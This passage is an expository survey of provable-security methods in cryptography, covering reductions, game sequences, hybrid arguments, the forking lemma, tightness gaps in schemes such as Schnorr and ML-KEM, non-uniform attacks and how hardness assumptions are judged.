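1. When A asks for the encryption of a message m, B picks a random r, queries its oracle on r, and returns (r, g(r) ⊕ m).
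2. When A submits m_0 and m_1, B tosses a coin to get b, picks a random string r*, and returns (r*, g(r*) ⊕ m_b).
3. If A asks for more encryptions, B answers as in step 1.
4. When A outputs its guess b′, B outputs 1 if b′ = b and 0 otherwise.

B never learns k and does not need it. It can mark A's answer because it chose b itself.

If g is F_k, A is playing exactly the real game. Let ε be A's advantage in that game. Then B outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. (If A is wrong more often than right, B reverses its answers.)

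If g is the random function f, there are two cases. If r* differs from the r in every other query, f(r*) is a uniformly random string that A has seen nowhere else, so it hides m_b as a one-time pad would and A guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2. If r* occurs in another query, A can subtract the message it submitted there from the ciphertext, recover f(r*), and decrypt the challenge. Each query uses r* with probability 2^-n, so the chance that any of the q queries does is at most q/2^n. B therefore outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2 + q/2^n.

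The difference between B's two probabilities is its advantage against the pseudorandom function, Adv_PRF(B). It is at least ε − q/2^n, so

Adv_CPA(A) ≤ Adv_PRF(B) + q/2^n.

B runs only slightly longer than A and makes only q + 1 oracle queries, so if A is PPT, B is too. If F is pseudorandom, the first term on the right is negligible. The second is also negligible, because a PPT adversary can make only a polynomial number of queries. Therefore, every PPT adversary has at most a negligible advantage.

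For n = 128 and q = 2^40, or about a trillion encryptions, the second term is 2^-88, roughly 3 × 10^-27. It corresponds to a real attack, in which the adversary waits for r* to repeat and otherwise guesses. This attack has an advantage of almost q/2^(n+1), so a better proof could at most halve the term. Nobody can calculate the first term, so a bound on it has to come from an assumption about F.

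### What the reduction needs from the adversary

B has to run A, answer its queries and read its output, but it doesn't need access to A's program. Nobody has to run B, because the proof only shows that B would exist if A did.

B's answers must be convincing, because the proof assumes only that A wins in the real game. As Kamara notes, an adversary that noticed a difference could refuse to output anything. In the proof above, A cannot notice a difference when g is F_k, because B's answers then have exactly the same distribution as the challenger's. When g is f, A may well notice a difference, but the proof still works because any change in how often A wins helps B tell f from F_k. A similar theorem about a trained AI system would need a B that can supply everything the system sees in the game, convincingly enough that the system behaves as it would in the real game.

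### Changing the game one step at a time

Schemes with many parts lead to complicated reductions. *Modern Public Key Cryptography* (Helminger, 2022) explains that such proofs are split into small steps because they are hard to check. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes the usual way to do this. The proof starts with the real security game and makes a series of small changes until the adversary's chance of winning is obvious. It must also show that each change barely affects that chance.

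The encryption proof above changes the game twice. Game 0 is the real game. In Game 1 the challenger replaces F_k with a random function f. If this noticeably changed an adversary's chance of winning, B could use that adversary to tell f from F_k. In Game 2 the challenger always hides m_b with a fresh random pad, so the game differs from Game 1 only if r* has occurred before. The ciphertext in Game 2 contains no information about b, so every adversary wins with probability 1/2.

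The step from Game 1 to Game 2 relies on what Shoup calls the Difference Lemma. Let S_1 and S_2 be the events that the adversary wins the two games, and suppose they coincide whenever some failure event E does not happen. Then

|Pr[S_1] − Pr[S_2]| ≤ Pr[E].

The cases without E contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel, leaving the difference between two numbers that both lie between 0 and Pr[E]. Shoup calls this fact completely trivial but thinks it deserves a name because these proofs use it so often. Many proofs also contain steps that only rewrite the game in an equivalent form to prepare for the next real change.

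ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme, needs only one alteration. It uses a group with a prime number of elements and a generator g. The receiver picks a secret random x and publishes g^x. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random y and sends (g^y, m·g^(xy)). The hardness assumption, decisional Diffie-Hellman, is that no efficient algorithm can tell triples (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) from triples (g^x, g^y, g^z), where z is random and unrelated to x and y. B receives a triple (U, V, W) of one type or the other. It gives A the public key U and the challenge (V, m_b·W), and outputs 1 if A guesses b correctly. If the triple is of the first type, A is playing the real game. If it is of the second type, W is random and hides the message completely, so A is right half the time. B's advantage therefore equals A's, with no loss in the reduction.

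Shoup warns that sequences of games only organise a proof, and that the ideas behind the scheme and its analysis have to come from elsewhere.

### The hybrid argument and its cost

Sometimes the number of steps grows with the number of samples or queries. Suppose no efficient test can tell a single sample of a distribution D_0 from a single sample of D_1. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* show that no efficient test can then tell L samples of one from L samples of the other, if L is polynomial and both distributions can be sampled efficiently.

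The proof uses a chain of mixed, or hybrid, lists. Hybrid i consists of i samples from D_0 followed by L − i samples from D_1. Hybrid 0 thus comes entirely from D_1 and hybrid L entirely from D_0, and neighbouring hybrids differ in one position. Let P_i be the probability that A outputs 1 on hybrid i. If A tells the two ends apart with advantage δ, then

δ = P_L − P_0 = (P_1 − P_0) + (P_2 − P_1) + … + (P_L − P_{L−1}).

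The L differences add up to δ, so their average is δ/L. B receives one sample and has to decide whether it came from D_0 or D_1. It picks a position j at random, puts its sample there, fills the places before it with samples from D_0 and those after it with samples from D_1, and runs A on the list. B doesn't need to find the position where A is most sensitive, because choosing at random gives it the average advantage, δ/L. A's advantage is therefore at most L times B's, so the bound weakens in proportion to the number of steps in the chain.

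The proof also needs the random choice of j because the number of steps may depend on n. When it does, the total change can be large even if each step, taken separately, is negligible. Suppose there are n steps, and step i changes the adversary's success by 1/2 when n = i and by nothing otherwise. Each step is negligible because it has no effect once n exceeds i, but the total change is 1/2 for every n. Choosing j at random gives a single B that handles all the steps at once, which rules this out.

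Shoup mentions the proof for the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali as an early hybrid argument of this kind. Their construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its input. It produces two strings from the key, then two more from each of those, and so on for n levels, forming a tree. The bits of x choose the left or right branch at each level, and the string at the end of the path is F_k(x). The proof replaces the pseudorandom strings with truly random ones level by level, and within each level it does this separately for every string that A's q queries reach, which can take nq steps. For n = 128 and q = 2^40, the bound on A's advantage is 2^47 times the advantage of an attack on the generator.

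A factor of L in the proof can come from the method of proof rather than from a weakness in the scheme. In the left-or-right version of the encryption game, a hybrid argument that switches the q ciphertexts one at a time from the left message to the right gives a bound of q·Adv_PRF + q²/2^n for the scheme above. A direct proof replaces F_k by a random function once, for all the ciphertexts. The adversary can then learn something only if two of the q random strings coincide. There are fewer than q²/2 pairs of strings, and each pair coincides with probability 2^-n, so the bound is Adv_PRF + q²/2^(n+1). For n = 128 and q = 2^40, the last term is 2^-49, and the direct proof avoids the hybrid argument's factor of 2^40 in front of Adv_PRF.

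### Signing without the secret key

Signatures create a difficulty for B that the encryption scheme did not. In the forgery game, A may request signatures on any messages, and B must supply them without the secret key. But if B could sign every message by itself, a forgery by A would not help B.

Many proofs avoid this problem by using the random oracle model, which treats a hash function H as a truly random function that everyone, including the adversary, can evaluate only by querying an oracle. In the reduction, B runs this oracle and so chooses the hash values. No real hash function is truly random, and Pointcheval and Stern (2000), in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, use the word "arguments" for results in this model.

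Helminger's example is a version of RSA in which the signature on m is the e-th root of H(m) modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. B's task is to find the e-th root of a random number c. For each message m_i that A asks about, B picks a random r_i. With probability p, B sets H(m_i) = r_i^e mod N, so it knows that the signature is r_i. Otherwise, B sets H(m_i) = c·r_i^e mod N. B cannot sign that message, but if A forges a signature on it, B can divide the forgery by r_i to get the e-th root of c.

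Both types of hash value are uniformly random, so A cannot tell which messages B can sign. B succeeds if all q messages A submits for signing have the first type and the message whose signature A forges has the second. B therefore solves the RSA problem with probability (1 − p)·p^q times A's probability of forging. The best choice is p = q/(q + 1), which makes the factor about 1/(2.7q). The loss arises here because B must guess in advance which message A will choose for its forgery.

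### Running the adversary twice

For some schemes a single forgery is not enough. Schnorr signatures are an example, and Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2020) list OpenSSL, OpenSSH and GnuPG among the software that uses a version of them. The scheme works with powers of a number g modulo a prime, where g has prime order d, meaning that its powers repeat after d steps. The signer has a secret x and publishes y = g^x. To sign m, the signer

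1. picks a random t and computes a = g^t,
2. computes the hash h = H(m, a),
3. computes z = t + h·x mod d, and publishes (a, z) as the signature.

Anyone can check that g^z = a·y^h. The scheme comes from an interactive proof in which a verifier sees the value a and then sends a random challenge. The hash function replaces the verifier.

One forgery gives B a single equation, z = t + h·x, with two unknowns, t and x. But if B has two forgeries with the same a and different hash values h and h′, it can subtract one equation from the other and obtain

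x = (z − z′)/(h − h′) mod d.

This is the discrete logarithm of y, which was assumed to be hard to compute. As a toy example, let y = 13 and g = 2, working modulo 23, where the powers of g repeat every d = 11 steps. Suppose both forgeries have a = 16, one with h = 3 and z = 3, the other with h′ = 5 and z′ = 6. Then x = (−3)/(−2) = 7 mod 11, and 2^7 = 128 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23.

To get two such forgeries, B rewinds A. It runs A once, recording A's random choices and the answers to its q hash queries. If A produces a forgery (m, a, z), it almost certainly queried H(m, a), say in query i, because otherwise it would have had to guess the hash value. B then restarts A with the same random choices and the same answers to the first i − 1 queries, so A's query i is again H(m, a). This time B answers that query and all later ones with new random values. If A forges again using query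 i, B has its second equation.

We can roughly estimate the probability that both runs succeed with the same query. Suppose A succeeds with probability ε and is equally likely to use any of its q queries. The first run succeeds with probability ε, and the second succeeds with the same query with probability ε/q, so the combined probability is ε²/q. It is higher if A favours some queries or if its chances depend on how the run began. A tiny correction accounts for the chance that the two hash values are the same. Pointcheval and Stern introduced this result as the forking lemma, and *An Explicit High-Moment Forking Lemma and its Applications to the Concrete Security of Multi-Signatures* credits Bellare and Neven (2006) with a general version that applies to other schemes.

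Pointcheval and Stern's own B restarts A from the beginning until it gets a forgery, which takes about 1/ε runs, and then restarts A repeatedly from the fork, which takes on the order of q/ε more. They bound B's expected running time by 120,686·qT/ε, where T is the running time of A.

B must also answer A's requests for signatures, which it does in much the same way as the simulator in a zero-knowledge proof. It chooses h and z at random, computes a = g^z/y^h, and sets H(m, a) = h. The resulting signature passes the check and has the same distribution as a real one. B can fail only if H(m, a) already has a value, which hardly ever happens because a is so unpredictable.

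Squaring ε weakens the guarantee considerably. If no feasible B computes discrete logarithms with probability above α, the two-run version shows only that ε is at most about √(qα). With α = 2^-100 and q = 2^40, that is 2^-30, or roughly one in a billion, so designers who rely on the proof need longer keys. Bellare and Dai (2020), in *The Multi-Base Discrete Logarithm Problem*, avoid both the rewinding and the square root by assuming that a different problem is hard. They show that this problem is about as hard as the ordinary discrete logarithm for generic algorithms, which use only the group's basic operations. But their better bound relies on an assumption that has had far less scrutiny than the discrete logarithm assumption.

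### What black-box proofs cannot do

All these reductions treat A as a black box that B runs without looking inside. Most constructions also treat their ingredients this way. The encryption scheme above, for example, works with any pseudorandom function. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption and digital signatures from any one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, with no two inputs sharing an output. But they had long failed to use one to build key agreement, in which two people with no shared secret agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

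Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990), in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, explained the failure. They imagined a world in which everyone has an oracle for a random permutation. This permutation is one-way, since even an adversary with unlimited computing time needs an enormous number of queries to invert it. They showed that in this world, an eavesdropper with enough computing power can break every key agreement protocol with only a polynomial number of queries.

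The eavesdropper follows the conversation between Alice and Bob round by round. In each round, it repeatedly makes up a random history for the speaker, consistent with the conversation and with everything it knows about the permutation so far, and puts the queries from that history to the real oracle. With high probability, it soon knows every query that Alice and Bob both made, and only those queries could give them an advantage over it.

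A black-box proof of security would have to hold in this world too. Its B would call the eavesdropper as a subroutine and invert the random permutation with a polynomial number of queries, which is impossible, so no such proof exists. Impagliazzo and Rudich also considered a looser kind of proof that has to deal only with efficient eavesdroppers. If P = NP, the eavesdropper can make up consistent histories efficiently, and the same contradiction follows. A proof of this looser kind would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

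The result limits the methods by which anyone could prove that one-way permutations imply key agreement. It does not show that the implication is false or that key agreement is impossible. Most cryptographers believe that both primitives exist, which would make the implication trivially true. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one general construction that escapes such limits, an identification scheme in which people publish f(x) and prove in zero knowledge that they know x. The proof of knowledge needs the actual program for f, not just an oracle that returns its values.

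Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan (2004), in *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives*, removed the condition about P and NP from the looser version and interpreted the barrier differently. A fully black-box reduction has to work for every adversary A, including one that no efficient algorithm could imitate. A theorem about efficient adversaries only has to cover those with short programs, and its proof may use the program. They showed that, apart from a technical qualification, if one-way functions imply key agreement at all, then some construction still treats the function as a black box, but its proof need not treat the adversary as a black box. Barak had recently published the first security proofs that use the adversary's program.

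## From polynomial time to concrete numbers

Asymptotic theorems do not determine how long a key should be, and using them to choose concrete numbers can lead to serious mistakes. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator repeatedly squares a number modulo n, a product of two secret primes, and outputs the last few bits of each result. By an asymptotic theorem, the number of bits it can safely output per squaring grows in proportion to log log n. Some authors took this to mean that a 768-bit n allows 9 bits, since log_2 log_2 n is about 9.6. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, put these figures into the two best versions of the theorem with explicit constants and found that neither version covers any adversary. One guarantees security only against adversaries whose running time is below a huge negative number, and the other only against those whose running time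 is below 2 to a large negative power, which is less than one step.

### Theorems with numbers in them

In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and their co-authors developed an alternative called concrete security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no adversary that runs for at most t steps has an advantage above ε. Most definitions also limit the number of oracle queries, q. Theorems in this framework are inequalities between numbers, so they don't depend on which running times count as efficient.

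An early theorem by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway concerns CBC-MAC, a method of computing a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. The sender cuts the message into m blocks and applies a block cipher such as AES to each in turn, mixing every result into the next block. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, use this theorem to show how a concrete argument works. For AES, which has 128-bit blocks, it reads

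Adv_MAC(q, t) ≤ Adv_AES(mq, t′) + (mq)²/2^127.

The left side is the highest advantage that any adversary with q queries and t steps can have in telling the tags from random strings. Adv_AES is the corresponding advantage in telling AES from a random permutation, and t′ is slightly larger than t. If the adversary can perform 2^100 bit operations and obtain tags on messages with 2^50 blocks in total, the last term is 2^100/2^127 = 2^-27. Cryptanalysts have studied AES intensively without finding a serious attack, so it seems reasonable to assume that Adv_AES is at most 2^-21. The adversary's advantage against CBC-MAC is then below 2^-20, or about one in a million.

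A theorem like this one is more useful than an assumption that CBC-MAC is secure, because it lets cryptanalysts concentrate on AES. Hundreds of protocols use AES, and there are too few cryptanalysts to study each protocol closely.

Concrete bounds also separate definitions that asymptotic theory treats as equivalent. If an adversary's advantage is at most 2^-60 when it sees one challenge ciphertext, a hybrid argument guarantees only that its advantage is at most 2^-20 when it sees 2^40 of them. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compares four definitions of security under chosen-plaintext attack. It ranks them as stronger or weaker by proving upper and lower bounds on the security lost in reductions between them.

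A scheme has "128 bits of security" if any attack with a high chance of success takes at least about 2^128 steps. For attacks that seldom succeed, cryptographers usually divide the running time by the success probability. For example, trying 2^88 of the 2^128 possible AES-128 keys succeeds with probability 2^-40, and 2^88/2^-40 = 2^128.

A scheme's security in bits is often much smaller than its key length. P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve group, has about 2^256 elements, but the standard method for computing discrete logarithms in it takes only about 2^128 steps. RSA needs a 3072-bit modulus for the same 128-bit security, because the best factoring algorithms are far faster than trying every possible factor.

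### What a loose reduction still guarantees

A reduction is tight if it turns an attack into a solution of the hard problem with almost no loss of speed or probability. The proof for Schnorr signatures is far from tight. If a forger succeeds with probability ε after q hash queries, running it twice gives an algorithm B that computes discrete logarithms with probability of only about ε²/q. For ε = 2^-40 and q = 2^60,

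ε²/q = 2^-80/2^60 = 2^-140.

If a hash query counts as one step, B takes at least 2^61 steps. In a group with 2^256 elements, the standard method succeeds in that time with probability about 2^-135, which is 32 times B's probability of success. The forger may therefore exist even if nobody improves on the standard method.

The theorem rules out a forger only if B would outperform every algorithm for discrete logarithms. It therefore excludes forgers that make 2^60 queries and succeed with probability above roughly 2^-37. It excludes no forger that makes more than about 2^85 queries, so in a 256-bit group the proof supports about 85 bits of security. The best known way to forge, however, is to compute the discrete logarithm, which takes 2^128 steps. A designer who wanted 128 bits from the proof would need a group of about 385 bits, which would make every signature longer and slower to compute.

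Koblitz and Menezes measure such losses by the tightness gap. If the adversary takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, the gap is T′ε/(Tε′). In the Schnorr example it is 2 × 2^-40/2^-140 = 2^101. They accept that a large gap may be harmless. Someone may find a better proof, a tight proof under a stronger assumption, or a convincing informal argument that the gap does not matter. But the gap may also reflect a real attack, and they argue that cryptographers should rule this out before dismissing it.

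Sometimes the loss does correspond to an attack. Suppose N people use the same method of computing tags, each with their own key, and the adversary wins by forging a tag for any of them. The natural proof works by guessing which user the adversary will choose, which loses a factor of N. If the method is deterministic, an attacker can collect everyone's tag on one message and compare each trial key with all N tags at once. With 128-bit keys and 2^40 users, the attacker finds one user's key after about 2^88 trials. In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) concluded that designers who ignore this gap get less security than they want, and questioned the practical value of loose proofs in general. Koblitz and Menezes give a second example, the cipher QUAD, which its designers supported with a loose proof. Yang and colleagues examined three sets of parameters that the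 designers had used to measure its speed. They broke the cipher for one set and the underlying hard problem for another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third.

Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, complain that leading researchers often fail to take large gaps seriously, even in protocols of practical importance. The researchers' position has some merit, because larger parameters slow things down for every user, and no known attack on Schnorr signatures exploits the loss from running the forger twice. Even a loose proof is evidence that the design has no gross flaw unrelated to the hard problem. But keeping the smaller parameters relies on a judgement about the design, because the theorem does not guarantee the missing bits of security. The attack on many users shows that this judgement can be wrong.

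A current example is ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of module learning with errors, which is roughly the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. In the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), Daniel Bernstein points out that Kyber's documentation first bases Kyber's security on this problem but states on page 19 that the reduction is not tight. The documentation does not give the size of the gap, and Bernstein presumes that the figure would be alarming.

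Bernstein had already exploited a simpler gap in FrodoKEM, a related scheme. In one version, if people send 2^40 ciphertexts to a single public key, a large attack that is feasible today will decrypt one of them. This disproved an official security claim, and the designers renamed that version "ephemeral" and issued a revised one. Bernstein does not report a similar attack on ML-KEM, only a risk that one exists. His post was part of a campaign against letting internet connections use ML-KEM without an older elliptic-curve method alongside it. But his complaint about the missing figure is fair, because without it nobody can tell how many bits of security the theorem supports.

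Supporters of ML-KEM also cite a theorem that any algorithm for solving random instances of its underlying problem could be used to solve the hardest instances of a related lattice problem. That theorem is asymptotic, and Bernstein notes that ML-KEM uses lattices of dimension at most 1,024. In 2023, Joel Gärtner worked out a complete proof for a simpler relative of the problem. He tried to make the dimension as small as possible, but it remained far above 10,000. The theorem therefore applies to a much larger cryptosystem than the one people use.

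### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

A further difficulty is that concrete security definitions require that no successful adversary exists within the limits, even one that nobody can write down. No fixed hash function can be collision-resistant in this sense. SHA-256, for example, produces 256-bit hashes. There are 2^257 − 1 strings of at most 256 bits and only 2^256 hashes, so two of these strings must have the same hash. A program that prints those two strings is very short, runs almost instantly and always succeeds, but nobody can write it because nobody knows the strings.

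The traditional solution is to define collision resistance for a large family of hash functions and give the adversary a randomly chosen member, since a short program cannot contain a collision for every member. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this is not how people use hash functions. The US standards agency NIST published SHA-1 as a single function and never indicated that it had drawn the function at random from a family. Cryptanalysts try to find a collision in that one function.

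Rogaway keeps the single function and changes how cryptographers state theorems. The usual theorem is that if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then so does an efficient algorithm for finding collisions. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because such an algorithm exists whether or not the protocol can be attacked. Rogaway instead requires the proof to give an explicit algorithm C that finds collisions when given an attack A on the protocol. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol then also knows how to find a collision.

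Take a scheme that signs the hash of each message with some inner signature method. C generates a key pair, signs whatever messages A requests, and waits for a forgery. If the forged message has the same hash as one that C signed, C outputs the two messages as a collision. Otherwise A has forged an inner signature on a new hash, and a second explicit algorithm, B, uses A to break the inner method. One of these must happen whenever A succeeds, so

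Adv_inner(B) + Adv_collision(C) ≥ Adv_scheme(A).

Theorems of this kind protect users for as long as nobody knows how to solve the underlying problem. In Rogaway's example, if it takes a century before anyone can factor huge numbers, signature schemes with explicit reductions from factoring are safe from forgery until then.

Bernstein and Lange reply that Rogaway never defines "explicitly given". Without that requirement, C could ignore A and print a collision, and the theorem would hold even for an insecure protocol. But the phrase "the program that prints the alphabetically first collision in SHA-256" describes exactly one fast program, and it is unclear why this is not explicit. Requiring the text of C to appear in the proof would exclude legitimate proofs, such as one by Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk that constructs q different algorithms for an arbitrary q. People can usually recognise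 a useful reduction, but this ability does not provide a mathematical definition of one.

The same difficulty affects ciphers and public-key systems. When Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway first published their CBC-MAC theorem, they counted only an adversary's execution time. Under that measure, a program containing a table of all 2^128 AES keys, sorted by how each encrypts a fixed block, could find the key with a quick lookup. They later added the length of the program to its running time, which rules out that table, but Bernstein and Lange showed that the new measure still allows attacks that use more cleverly designed tables.

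One of their attacks computes discrete logarithms in P-256. The standard method follows pseudorandom walks through the group until two of them meet. Suppose the attacker already has a table of the endpoints of 2^85 walks, each 2^85 steps long and starting from an element whose logarithm is known. Together these walks cover about 2^170 elements. A new walk of 2^86 steps from the target has a good chance of hitting one of these elements, because 2^86 × 2^170 = 2^256, the size of the group. From there it follows the old walk to its endpoint, which the attacker looks up in the table to find the target's logarithm. By the standard definition, P-256 therefore has only about 86 bits of security.

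Computing the table takes about 2^170 steps, or four trillion times as many as breaking P-256 in the ordinary way. Bernstein and Lange describe similar attacks on AES-128 and RSA-3072, and stress that none of them endangers users. But the attacks undermine the argument for security. A typical concrete theorem assumes that no algorithm within the limit breaks AES or P-256, and the evidence for this is that cryptanalysts have looked for one and failed. Although their failure is good evidence that nobody can find such an algorithm, it is poor evidence that none exists.

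Confusing the two led to a dispute over HMAC, a popular way of computing tags with a hash function. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for a close relative called NMAC. The reduction uses a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. Such a pair exists but is infeasible to find. To turn the theorem into numbers, Bellare assumed that the best attack on the hash function's inner step was guessing the key. For messages of up to 2^20 blocks, this made NMAC with the hash function MD5 secure up to about 2^44 queries. Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that because the reduction uses a pair that is infeasible to find, the inner step must also resist attacks that are infeasible to find. Some simple attacks of that kind do much better than guessing the key, and they lower the guarantee to at most 2^22 queries.

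Bernstein (2012), in *The HMAC brawl*, records that Koblitz and Menezes called this a "fundamental flaw" in the proof and that Bellare strongly objected to that wording. Bellare also told them that concrete security had always allowed such algorithms, and that he had not expected any reader to be unaware of this. His reply defends the theorem but not the figure of 2^44, which relied on a search for attacks that people could carry out.

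Many theorists prefer to allow unfindable adversaries, often called non-uniform, because a scheme that resists them also resists all the others. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the theorem must then assume that the hard problem resists unfindable algorithms too. The theorem as a whole is no stronger, because its assumption becomes stronger along with its conclusion.

Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes to the definitions. The first is to measure an attack by the area of the chip that runs it multiplied by the running time. The attacker could fill the enormous area needed for a table of 2^85 entries with processors instead, and by this measure the table gives no advantage against P-256. The second is to count an attack only if a small program with limited resources can print it. They concede that the size limit needs a justification, since people working together have already written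 programs of several gigabytes. They argue that a short program could simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and then looks for attacks, but acknowledge that the evolution might be too slow.

A definition of this second kind fits AI systems fairly well. A training run is a program with limited computation that outputs a much larger program, the trained model. A guarantee for trained systems could therefore leave out models that no feasible training run would produce, but it would have to state how much computation training and the finished model may each use.

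## Hardness assumptions and how AI tested them in 2026

A reduction leaves open whether its underlying problem is hard, and nobody has proved this for any problem that cryptographers use.

Proving that one-way functions exist is difficult because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Suppose an attacker has an output y of a function f and wants an n-bit input x with f(x) = y. The attacker can ask whether some such x begins with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and repeat this for each later bit, finding all of x after about n questions. Each question belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" (here, x itself). If P = NP, efficient algorithms can answer all these questions, so no function is one-way.

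### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself show that secure ciphers exist. P ≠ NP means that for some problems in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. A cipher needs a problem that is hard on the random instances its users generate, a property theorists call average-case hardness.

A problem can be NP-complete and still be easy on random inputs. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. An efficient algorithm that works for every network would prove P = NP. But consider a random network of 10,000 points in which each pair is linked with probability 1/2. Four points that are all linked to one another need four colours, and any given four are linked in this way with probability 2^-6. The points can be split into 2,500 separate groups of four. The chance that no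 group is fully linked is (63/64)^2500, less than one in 10^17, so a program that always answers "no" is almost never wrong on these networks.

Users also need to generate hard instances together with their solutions, since the solution serves as the secret key. In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Zhang (2026) asks whether cryptography could rest on problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Zhang acknowledges that this impossibility only rules out an algorithm that solves every instance, and does not make particular instances hard. The impossibility also disappears once users need short solutions that they can check quickly, because an attacker can then find one by trying them all. Security then depends, as usual, on how long that search takes.

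Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995). He imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers the teacher can show to the class.

- In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds, and Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check.
- In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but hard instances are so rare that the teacher needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it.
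- In Pessiland, the teacher can easily produce hard instances but cannot produce their answers along with them. There are no one-way functions.
- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. The teacher picks x, sets f(x) as the problem and reveals x afterwards. Pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption and signatures are possible, but public-key encryption is not.
- In Cryptomania, public-key encryption exists too, and the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem and its answer by talking in front of Gauss.

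Nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica, and nearly all of modern cryptography is impossible in Heuristica and Pessiland. The barrier Impagliazzo and Rudich found for key agreement lies between Minicrypt and Cryptomania, which is why one-way functions alone do not seem to be enough for public-key encryption.

Even Algorithmica, the hypothetical world where P = NP, might be harmless to cryptography in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that the effect would depend on how efficient the algorithms were. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would need 2^700 steps for n = 128.

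### How cryptographers grade assumptions

Without proofs, cryptographers rely on indirect evidence, beginning with the record of failed attacks. In April 2024, Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), the general version of the problem behind ML-KEM, in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024). Nine days later, *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024) reported that Chen had found a bug and did not know how to fix it. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found the same bug independently. Daniel Simon claimed a similar result in August 2026. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved by 15 August that Simon's algorithm cannot work, however one analyses it. Each failure is slight evidence for the hardness assumption, since experts who study a flawed attack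 also look for ways to repair it.

A simple assumption deserves more trust than a complicated one of the same age, because more people understand it and try to break it. Factoring, for example, takes one line to state. An assumption with many parameters, or one tailored to a single scheme, may have been studied seriously only by its inventors.

A few problems have the further advantage that their random instances are provably as hard as their worst ones. The discrete logarithm is the simplest example. Suppose an algorithm finds x from g^x for only 1 per cent of the elements in a group, and the target y = g^x is not one of them. The attacker picks a random r and gives the algorithm y·g^r, which is a uniformly random element. If the algorithm succeeds, it returns x + r, and the attacker subtracts r to get x. Otherwise the attacker tries another r, succeeding after about 100 attempts on average.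 So within one group, either almost all instances are hard or none are.

Lattice problems have a more ambitious link of this kind. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space, and a typical hard problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector. Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating this length in every n-dimensional lattice. So if the approximation is hard for quantum computers in even some lattices, random LWE instances are hard too. But with the parameters in Chen's paper, the approximation could be wrong by a factor of about n^4.5, which is more than a trillion for n = 512. Approximating the length that loosely is very unlikely to be NP-complete, so P ≠ NP would not show that it is hard.

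In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor proposed also judging an assumption by how someone could show that it is false. To test the assumption that factoring is hard, one can publish a random product of two large primes. Anyone who can factor such numbers can prove it by sending the factors, which are quick to check. Cryptographers call an assumption falsifiable if an efficient challenger can run a game with an adversary and tell whether the adversary has won.

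Some assumptions have no such test. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption concerns an adversary who receives g and g^a and outputs a pair (C, C^a). The adversary can make such a pair by choosing c and computing g^c and (g^a)^c. The assumption is that there is no other way, or more exactly, that for every efficient adversary there is an efficient "extractor" that outputs c when given the adversary's program and random bits. Refuting it would require exhibiting an adversary and showing that every efficient extractor fails, which no challenger can check by playing a game.

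Gentry and Wichs showed in 2011 that cryptographers cannot always avoid unfalsifiable assumptions. They considered proof systems in which one very short message convinces a verifier of any true NP statement. Suppose a black-box reduction B can use any adversary that proves false statements to win the game that defines some falsifiable assumption. Gentry and Wichs describe an adversary with unlimited computing power whose false statements and proofs look, to any efficient algorithm, like true statements with honest proofs. B and the game's challenger are efficient, so they cannot tell if an efficient program replaces this adversary and sends true statements with honest proofs. B still wins with that program, so an efficient algorithm can win the game and the assumption is false. The result assumes that certain problems are very hard, and it does not cover reductions that use the adversary's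 code.

Falsifiability alone is a low standard. "This encryption scheme is secure" is falsifiable, because the security game tests it, but a theorem that starts from this assumption proves nothing new. In a 2016 position paper, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai therefore asked for assumptions that can be stated as problems with efficiently generated instances, without reference to the scheme they support.

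### HAWK and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

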